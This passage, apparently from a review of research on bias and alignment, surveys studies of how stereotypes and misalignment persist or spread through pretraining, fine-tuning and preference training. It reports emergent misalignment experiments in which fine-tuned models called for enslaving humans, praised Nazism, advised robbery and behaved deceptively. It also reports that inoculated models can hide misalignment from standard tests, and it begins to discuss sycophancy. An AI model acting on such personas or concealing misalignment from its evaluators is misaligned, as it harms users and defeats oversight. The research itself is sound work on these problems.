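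Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data to correct the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. A widely used pretrained network, fine-tuned on data with the same proportion, had a false positive rate 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut it to 5 points with a small loss. The test photos stayed at 20%, so the best fine-tuning data deliberately differed from the cases the model would face. Collecting extra photos costs money, but giving more weight to existing ones also helped. Weighting them to give women an effective share of 30% cut the gap from 45 points to 34.

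Wang and Russakovsky think their result differed from Salman and colleagues' because they didn't freeze any layers. That is probably part of the reason, but Salman and colleagues' dog and cat classifier kept its bias even when every layer could change. Its fine-tuning photos contained no people, so nothing in them contradicted what it had learned about people. Wang and Russakovsky's photos showed both men and women, with and without eye bags. The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning overwrites a bias only when the new examples contradict it and training can change the layers that carry it.

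### Text classifiers and shared biases

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, to guess people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men, going by the pronouns in the original text. They also tried altering the pretrained model before fine-tuning, by adding random noise to it, running an algorithm that removes gender from its representations, or replacing its weights with random ones to erase its pretraining.

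Reducing the pretrained model's bias made little difference to the finished classifier. At every strength of the debiasing algorithm, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. The gender gaps for the 28 occupations were almost the same with and without pretraining, with a correlation of 0.93. The share of women among each occupation's fine-tuning biographies predicted these gaps much better than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% rise in that share went with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's success rate for women relative to men, while a large cut in the pretrained model's bias went with a change of only 0.5%.

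The fine-tuning data supplied much the same bias again, because the biographies came from the same web culture as the pretraining text. So the result doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the bias, though it seems to support the overwriting view. Steed and colleagues also deleted biographies of the more common sex in each occupation, but the gaps hardly changed, because balancing the numbers doesn't alter the other words that people use about male and female surgeons.

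Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments on BERT, a closely related model, and found a better way to edit the biographies. They deleted the 75 words that BERT represents as most similar to "he" or "she", and the gap shrank in every occupation.

The title of Baksi and colleagues' paper doesn't fit their other task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. Classifiers trained for this often flag harmless comments that mention certain groups, such as gay people. Deleting every mention of these groups from the fine-tuning comments reduced the bias only if the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Baksi and colleagues suspect that it had learned this from insults on the web. Deletion may have failed because, as in the weighted-sum model, nothing corrects the weight of a word that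 never appears in the fine-tuning data. Adding comments that use the word harmlessly would probably work better.

Some debiasing survives a later round of fine-tuning. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa on half of a hate-speech dataset, with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim", and then on the other half without the penalty. They measured how much false alarms varied between groups (lower is better). The score was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when the first round had no penalty and 21.5 without a first round. Applying the penalty in the final round lowered the score further, to 4.8.

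Jin and colleagues found that after the penalty, the model's reliance on these words was less likely to change early in the next round. Steed and colleagues' algorithm edited the model's representations without training it on a similar task, which may be why its effects didn't last.

### Stereotypes from the first training step to the last

The classifiers in these experiments each learned one task, whereas a chatbot goes through several general-purpose training stages. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes through all of these stages. They tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Their most detailed results are for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

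One of their main tests, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and the second says the same about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Stage of OLMo 2 1B | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
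|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 7% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| After extra training on selected text | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| After preference training | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 43.2% |
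| Finished model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Most of the rise came in the first 7% of pretraining, and nearly two-thirds of the rise came in the first 0.5%. Fine-tuning and preference training then changed the overall score by at most a point, although the score for race fell by about 4 points.

The untrained model has random weights and has learned nothing about religion, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs. The wording of the sentences, perhaps including how they split into tokens, must therefore affect the score. This means that 50% isn't a reliable baseline for an unbiased model, and a final score of 44% doesn't show that the model is free of religious stereotypes.

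Yahia and colleagues think stereotypes appear early because they are partly patterns in which words occur together, and a model has to learn such patterns to predict text at all. To check this, they measured how strongly words go together in each model's pretraining text, using

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two words appear within 40 words of each other with how often they would by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lazy" appears near "Italy" four times as often as chance would predict and "diligent" twice as often. The scores are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, 2 and 1, and the difference of 1 is in the direction of the stereotype that Italians are lazy.

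The model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more when this difference was larger, even after the researchers adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. The correlation was absent before training, appeared by step 2,000 of nearly two million, and largely remained after fine-tuning and preference training.

### Different data and different seeds

If stereotypes come from the training text, different text should change them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data, and the models' scores on CrowS-Pairs, a stereotype benchmark, ranged from 52% to just under 60%. The lowest-scoring model was trained on a web dataset filtered to keep only the 3% rated most educational. The model trained on the unfiltered dataset scored 59%. On StereoSet, a similar benchmark, the same filter lowered the score only from 62% to 60%.

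Other changes had mixed effects. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Another quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one dataset and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so many of these differences could be noise.

The researchers also tested ten small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their overall scores were within 4 points of each other, but their physical-appearance scores ranged from 46% to 65%. The benchmark has only 72 pairs on physical appearance, so that 19-point spread amounts to 14 pairs. Ten models that answered by tossing a slightly weighted coin for each pair would typically differ by about that much. The seed clearly affects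 a model's answers to particular pairs, but the spread is weak evidence that it makes some models generally more prejudiced about looks than others.

### Swapping activity between two models

A model could keep the same score after fine-tuning but arrive at it in a different way. Yahia and colleagues checked for this with *activation patching*, which copies some of a model's internal activity from one run into another. For the sentences about lazy and diligent Italians, the test works like this:

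1. The model reads both sentences normally, and the researchers measure how much it prefers the stereotyped one.
2. They add random noise to its representation of "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. They keep the noise but restore the original activity for one word in one layer, and measure how much of the preference returns.

The result is

share recovered = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

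For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 before fine-tuning, the normal preference was 0.241, and the noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the activity for the group word in the first layer recovered 70% of the loss, raising the preference to about 0.212.

The researchers then put activity from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, and vice versa, for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. This worked almost as well as using the model's own activity. For the group word in the first layer, the share recovered never differed by more than 0.024. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to represent these stereotypes in much the same way, and in the same places, as they did before fine-tuning.

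The later training stages hardly changed the weights, which makes this result less surprising. Adding noise to the group word also left 60% of OLMo 2's gender preference in place. The noise may not have hidden the word completely, or the model may partly prefer the stereotyped wording whoever the sentence is about.

### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning and preference training leave the stereotypes they studied mostly in place. They conclude that effective debiasing requires changes to pretraining, but they didn't test training aimed at the stereotypes, so their evidence doesn't show that it would fail. Wang and Russakovsky removed most of a bias by choosing examples that contradicted it.

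It is also unclear whether changing pretraining would work. None of the 25 datasets brought both benchmarks close to 50%. Steed and colleagues found that even removing pretraining barely changed the gaps between male and female surgeons or nurses. Cleaner pretraining data isn't always better either, since pretraining on toxic text from 4chan made a model easier to detoxify later, as described in the previous section.

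The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and those in the patching experiments had between 1 and 1.5 billion. More importantly, the benchmarks measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence, not how it would treat a job applicant. The study also included a question-answering test, but the smaller models often favoured a particular answer letter, which made the test's bias scores unreliable.

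On the persona view, a model could keep its stereotyped word associations while the Assistant learns not to act on them. Tests that score bare sentences would not detect that change. The older and newer findings can therefore both be right, because word associations from pretraining can persist even while a classifier's decisions follow its fine-tuning data.

### Reward models inherit values too

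In preference training, developers usually build the reward model from a language model that already has biases. The reward model stands in for the people whose judgments are supposed to correct the base model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The paper then compared how the models ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", which concern relationships.

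Across 54 versions of the questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma reward models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

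The same difference appeared in the Llama and Gemma language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities the two families gave to each answer, ignoring words neither was likely to use. In all 21 pairings of different sizes, Llama gave relatively more probability to "freedom" and Gemma to "love".

To rule out differences in the preference data, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to largely overcome the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, another model family, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 preferences.

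Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have closed the gap between those models with less data.

Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't a prejudice against anyone, and one-word answers are only weak evidence of how a reward model would score a long reply. Still, two developers could collect identical preferences from the same people and end up rewarding different values because they started from different base models.

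## Does narrow training have narrow effects?

The hiring classifier can output only a predicted rating. If its developers train it further on bad records, its ratings get worse, but it can't start giving dangerous medical advice. For classifiers, it was reasonable to expect narrow training to have narrow effects, because a model with one output can only get better or worse at one task, and a developer who tests it on that task has tested everything it does.

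A language model uses the same weights to write code, give medical advice and discuss politics, so training it on one of these tasks could change how it does the others. Researchers already knew that a network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, but not many expected that training on a few thousand programming examples could make a model harmful in general.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

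In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every training answer was code with a security flaw, without comments or other text. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

It also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. Another language model scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers left out the incoherent ones. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*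 (Nadaf, 2026) notes that it was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

This is called emergent misalignment, and it differs from a loss of the model's safety training. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment, and the insecure-code model still usually refused such requests. Base models, which have had no safety training, also became misaligned after training on insecure code.

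The most informative control used the same flawed code but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code explicitly, for example to teach a class. Training on this version did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered as well as their content.

The effect also occurs when the training data isn't code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it after training on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, school maths and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle mistakes led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a quick look through the data is not a reliable check.

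### Inoculation prompting

The control with the class suggests a way to prevent the problem. In *inoculation prompting*, developers train the model on examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The outputs in the training data stay the same.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on harmless habits. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 learned both habits from these examples. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question, the model still often used capitals on new questions, but it answered in English.

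Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Next-token training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so there is little left to learn. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so the model still has to learn to use them.

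The same method works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code and on two other datasets. The models still learned the narrow task, and the insecure-code model still wrote insecure code when prompted without the instruction.

The meaning of the instruction matters. One successful version told the model that its code often had a subtle error. A placebo with very similar wording, but no mention of errors, did not help. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that instructions often fail to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refuses. This is a problem because earlier work found that inoculation works better when the instruction brings out the behaviour more strongly.

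Inoculation may also hide some of the misalignment instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still give misaligned answers to unrelated questions when told "You write insecure code", an instruction they had not used in training. They found a similar pattern in models trained on code for a class. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could miss the misalignment.

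### Old names for birds

Narrow training can have broad effects even when nothing in the data is harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

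A classifier trained on the same list would have learned some old bird names. The names had once been correct, so a reviewer checking for errors or abuse would have had little reason to worry about wider effects. Ideally, an explanation of emergent misalignment should also cover this result, which is hard to do if the explanation relies only on harmful data.

### A change of persona

On the persona view, fine-tuning changes which character the model writes as. The insecure code looks like the work of a saboteur, and the bird names like that of a 19th-century naturalist. Each character has opinions on many other subjects, so the model's answers on those subjects would change too.

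Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity rose after training on wrong answers, then steered the model with each one.

The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

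The change was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. This is easier to explain if the first round of training brought out a different character than if it rewrote much of what the model knew.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. They searched a million documents from a pretraining dataset for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

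A simpler test changes only the model's name. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues compare models trained on secure and insecure code. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the chat format called it "Assistant", but only 6% when the format called it "User_2". The secure-code model stayed below 3% with either name. If training had only taught the insecure-code model to produce harmful text, the name should have mattered much less.

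Nadaf tried to isolate the persona directly. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Throughout fine-tuning, Nadaf then removed the directions that captured this difference. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

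This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, and may have blocked the training altogether. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of asking for insecure code. Models trained on insecure code requested for a class gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on ordinary insecure code. The persona view predicts the opposite order. These results come from one fairly small model, so they don't overturn the original control, but they make it less certain that apparent intent has the same effect in every model.

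The persona view also has trouble explaining changes outside the Assistant's own answers. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) repeats the coin-flip test described earlier, this time on open chat models, and finds that they also favoured the harmless task when they wrote the user's message. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened this preference in two Qwen models, and fine-tuning on bad sports or financial advice reversed it in Llama 3.1 8B. The training data contained nothing about coin flips or what users want. A defender of the persona view can say that the Assistant's character also influences what the model writes as the user, but that would mean the character is not a separate part of the model that fine-tuning can swap.

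Tan and colleagues got emergent misalignment by training on answers that expressed unusual but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model inferred malicious intent from these answers. The persona view could have explained the result just as well if the model had only become eccentric, which illustrates the earlier worry about choosing a suitable character after seeing the result.

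### A general rule that is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both behaviors fit the training data, because it contains only medical questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that models learn to give bad advice about everything because that is easier.

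They showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. But the general rule was more efficient, because it fitted the data equally well with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, because small disturbances to the model damaged the general rule less. This makes sense if the narrow rule needs two parts, one that makes the advice bad and another that switches this off outside medicine.

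The bird names fit this explanation well. "It is the 19th century" is a simpler rule than "It is the 19th century, but only for birds", and the training data has no examples on other topics that could distinguish the two.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could produce a narrower solution when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well but behaved noticeably better on other questions. This is consistent with the general rule being easier to learn, but the test covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention.

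The explanation is less helpful for predicting which general rule a model will learn. "Be malicious", "be careless" and "give wrong answers" would all fit bad medical advice. When Betley and colleagues trained a base model on code, it answered every question with code, whether the training code was secure or not. It had apparently learned the general rule "write code". The researchers could measure misalignment only by asking their questions as part of a web programming task.

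To predict the result, we would need to know in advance which rules are easy for a particular model to learn. The persona view could help with this, since adopting a character learned in pretraining may be an easy way to fit the data. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible, with simplicity explaining why the change is broad and the persona explaining the form it takes.

### Similarity to the training data

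Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that both explanations make the effect sound stranger than it is. A classifier trained on photos of cats usually does better on photos that resemble its training photos. They think emergent misalignment works in much the same way, and is strongest on questions that resemble the training data.

To test this, they measured how the original model represented each question before the harmful fine-tuning. Let *h* be its internal activity at the end of a question and *μ* its average activity across the training questions. The distance between them is

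distance = 1 − (*h* · *μ*) / (‖*h*‖‖*μ*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers to 822 questions from real users that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance rises. In the models without the harmful fine-tuning, it was only −0.07, so the nearby questions were not simply ones that any model tends to answer harmfully.

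The correlation for individual questions is probably weaker than −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the variation. They also reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

Misalignment depended heavily on the format of the training data. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code-completion requests, and insecure code as conversations with a user asking for advice. Changing the format while keeping the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Training on advice, which looks more like the test questions, generally produced more misalignment than training on code.

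Betley and colleagues had seen a related effect in GPT-4o trained on insecure code, which gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions when asked to answer in the form of Python code. This doesn't obviously follow from the persona view, because a malicious character should be malicious in any format.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had only told to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for four fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the same models with the evil instruction. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't produce a general evil persona. However, the second average combines very different results, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's correlation was almost the same when it was fine-tuned. A persona could also depend on context, so the results are stronger evidence against a complete change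 of character than against a partial one.

They make a stronger case against a single internal direction for misalignment. Removing such a direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. But removing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. The model apparently represents misalignment from bad medical advice differently from misalignment from insecure code.

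Similarity explains where the harm appears much better than why it appears. The distance depends only on the questions, so it is the same whether the training answers are good or bad. But when Wang and colleagues trained models on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. Inoculation is also hard to explain by distance alone, because the placebo instruction changed the training prompts about as much as the successful one but didn't prevent the misalignment.

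Distance also hardly predicts the effect of small changes to a question. Adding random tokens to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but it could change the harm score by more than 50 points out of 100. The correlations between distance and these changes were only −0.12 to −0.06. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 by fitting a direction to the harm scores of models that they had already fine-tuned, so they did not predict these changes before training.

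### How much depends on measurement

Many papers on emergent misalignment use the original eight questions and report one overall rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data.

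Twelve of the datasets also had a control model, trained on the same questions with good answers. The control models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain most of the effect. Insecure code, the best-known example of emergent misalignment, has one of the weaker controls because the secure-code dataset shares fewer than 5% of the insecure-code prompts.

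The benchmark measures how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour the model uses up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If discrimination rises from 10% to 28% of answers, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model shows the behaviour every time. These are the average results for four of the eight models:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Change in ability tests |
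|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | −1.7 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.2 points |

The amount of misalignment varies greatly between models. Betley and colleagues found more of it in stronger OpenAI models, rising to about 50% for GPT-4.1, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their two newest models were the least affected. Qwen3.8-27B may have been less affected partly because the fine-tuning method changed only some of its unusual architecture. Ministral scored high for misalignment but also lost some general ability, so part of its score may reflect mistakes that the benchmark counts as misalignment.

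The deception scores also need careful reading, because the models already behaved deceptively in 46% to 70% of cases before the harmful fine-tuning. In a model that starts at 60%, Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425 would mean an increase to 77%, which is serious but smaller than a reader might assume from the shift alone.

The original eight questions measured the overall size of the change reasonably well but missed a lot of detail. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the original questions but a discrimination shift of 0.18. A company that used only the original questions would have concluded that the training was safe, and might then have used the model to screen job applicants.

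Even good training answers can cause some harm. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most or the least popular answers to chemistry questions from a website. Both sets led to broad misalignment, though the unpopular answers led to more. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can undo some safety training, and that researchers who don't use a matched control may mistake this loss for an effect of harmful content.

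### From one group to another

None of these experiments trained a model on prejudice against one group and then tested whether it became prejudiced against others. The closest tests instead reduce one bias and check what happens to the rest.

The expectation that narrow training has narrow effects was already doubtful for classifiers. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) cites earlier work in which making a model fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others in 57.5% of cases on average. A classifier has only one output, but its decisions affect many groups, so moving the boundary between "hire" and "reject" to help women may also change the results for older applicants.

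Paraschou and colleagues tested this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used preference training with 3,847 multiple-choice questions to reduce gender bias. In one question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say which is good at the job. The correct answer is "Not answerable" if the text gives no evidence, and one of the teachers if it mentions experience and reviews.

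Models trained on both kinds of question became more accurate on most of the other attributes. But on questions without enough evidence, accuracy about people's physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability. Training against gender bias therefore improved accuracy for some groups and reduced it for others, which the average did not show.

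A lower score on these questions means the model named a person more often when it should have declined to answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it named the person who fits the stereotype. Half of the training questions had an answer in the text, so the models may also have learned to name somebody more readily.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found similar side effects across ten models. Reducing one kind of stereotype (race, gender, religion or profession) often made another worse. However, they changed the models' internal activity, edited a few weights or added instructions to the prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about training. The religion test had only 78 items, so each item changes the score by 1.3 points.

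Training data can also introduce a new bias even if every example would pass review on its own. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models trained only on answers that were appropriate in their own setting. Their rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, because the models used behaviour they had learned in one context in others where it was wrong.

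These results make it unsafe to assume that a change aimed at one group will affect only that group. They don't show that prejudice spreads the way malice seems to, because a model that gets better on gender and worse on appearance hasn't obviously become a more or less bigoted character. The discrimination that followed training on insecure code fits the persona view better, but the control for that dataset was weak, which limits what we can conclude.

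### Predictions before training

Most of these explanations came after the results. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that emergent misalignment surprised even researchers in the field. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about fairness research, where developers can measure bias in a finished model and try to reduce it, but can't predict which changes to the data would produce the model they want.

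Li and colleagues have come closest to a prediction, since they can calculate the distance before fine-tuning begins. To test it properly, they would need to choose the layer in advance and use it on new models and datasets. Zhang and colleagues used the models' internal activity before fine-tuning to explain between 20% and 50% of the variation in harm scores, but they needed scores from the fine-tuned models to fit the relationship.

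Nadaf used the first step of training to forecast how much the model's preference for misaligned answers would change on each question. The forecasts correlated with the later changes at between 0.77 and 0.80. Most of this correlation reflected how easily the model's answers to a question shift under any training, including training on code for a class, so the forecast is little help in judging whether a particular dataset is dangerous.

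Wang and colleagues found a useful early warning of misalignment, though not a way to predict it. Their persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad. The usual tests detected no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

A better experiment would use cases where the explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers plan to fine-tune a model on hiring advice that underrates women, and want to know whether the model will also underrate older applicants. They could write the advice both as ordinary conversation and as code. In one version of each, the user would ask for honest advice, and in the other, for an example of sexism to use in a class.

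The persona view predicts that the "honest" versions will spread to age in both formats, while the versions for a class will not. The similarity explanation predicts that the spread will depend mainly on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions, including their format. The simplicity explanation predicts that prejudice will spread if the model learns "underrate people who aren't young men" more easily than "underrate women", so its supporters would first have to measure how easily the model learns each rule.

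Another possibility is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose adding a penalty to harmful fine-tuning that discourages changes in how the model answers questionnaires as each character. If the Assistant still becomes harmful while the other characters stay distinct, a change of persona is the better explanation. If the harm disappears, that damage was probably an important part of the cause.

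## Does preference training reduce bias or change its form?

The idea that training on human judgments reproduces those judgments comes from classifiers, which are trained to match their labels. If 60% of the labels for a certain kind of applicant are "qualified", the classifier with the lowest loss gives such applicants a 60% chance of being qualified. Preference training instead rewards high scores, and a model can often raise its score by giving the favoured answer more often than the raters chose it.

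### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Developers usually limit how far the model can go in pursuit of reward. They subtract a penalty that grows as its answers move away from those of the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the best possible result under this standard objective:

P_trained(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

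Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r is its reward. The number β sets how closely the trained model must stay to the starting model, so a small β lets the reward dominate. Direct preference optimization, which Olmo 3's developers used, has the same optimum if its assumptions about the raters hold, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

The rewards come from comparisons. In the usual model, the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B are exp(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and the rewards differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

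Suppose the starting model also gives A 60% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, from 1.5 to 2.25, and the trained model gives A 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the reward gap counts ten times as much, so training multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the trained model gives A about 99% of the time. Users would almost never see B, even though raters preferred it in four comparisons out of ten.

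The raters' preference is the same in every row of this table:

| Starting model gives A | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 40% | 50% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 99% |

With β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the starting model was evenly split. With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as ignoring minority preferences. But the result isn't always more one-sided than people are. A model that starts at 40% and trains with β = 1 ends up evenly split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* warns that the outcome depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison.

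A low temperature has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of a model that writes "she" for almost every nurse. But setting the temperature back to 1 restores the original proportions, whereas preference training changes the proportions even at temperature 1.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. It often gets stronger after preference training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula above to work out when this should happen. For a question on which the user holds a false belief, they show that

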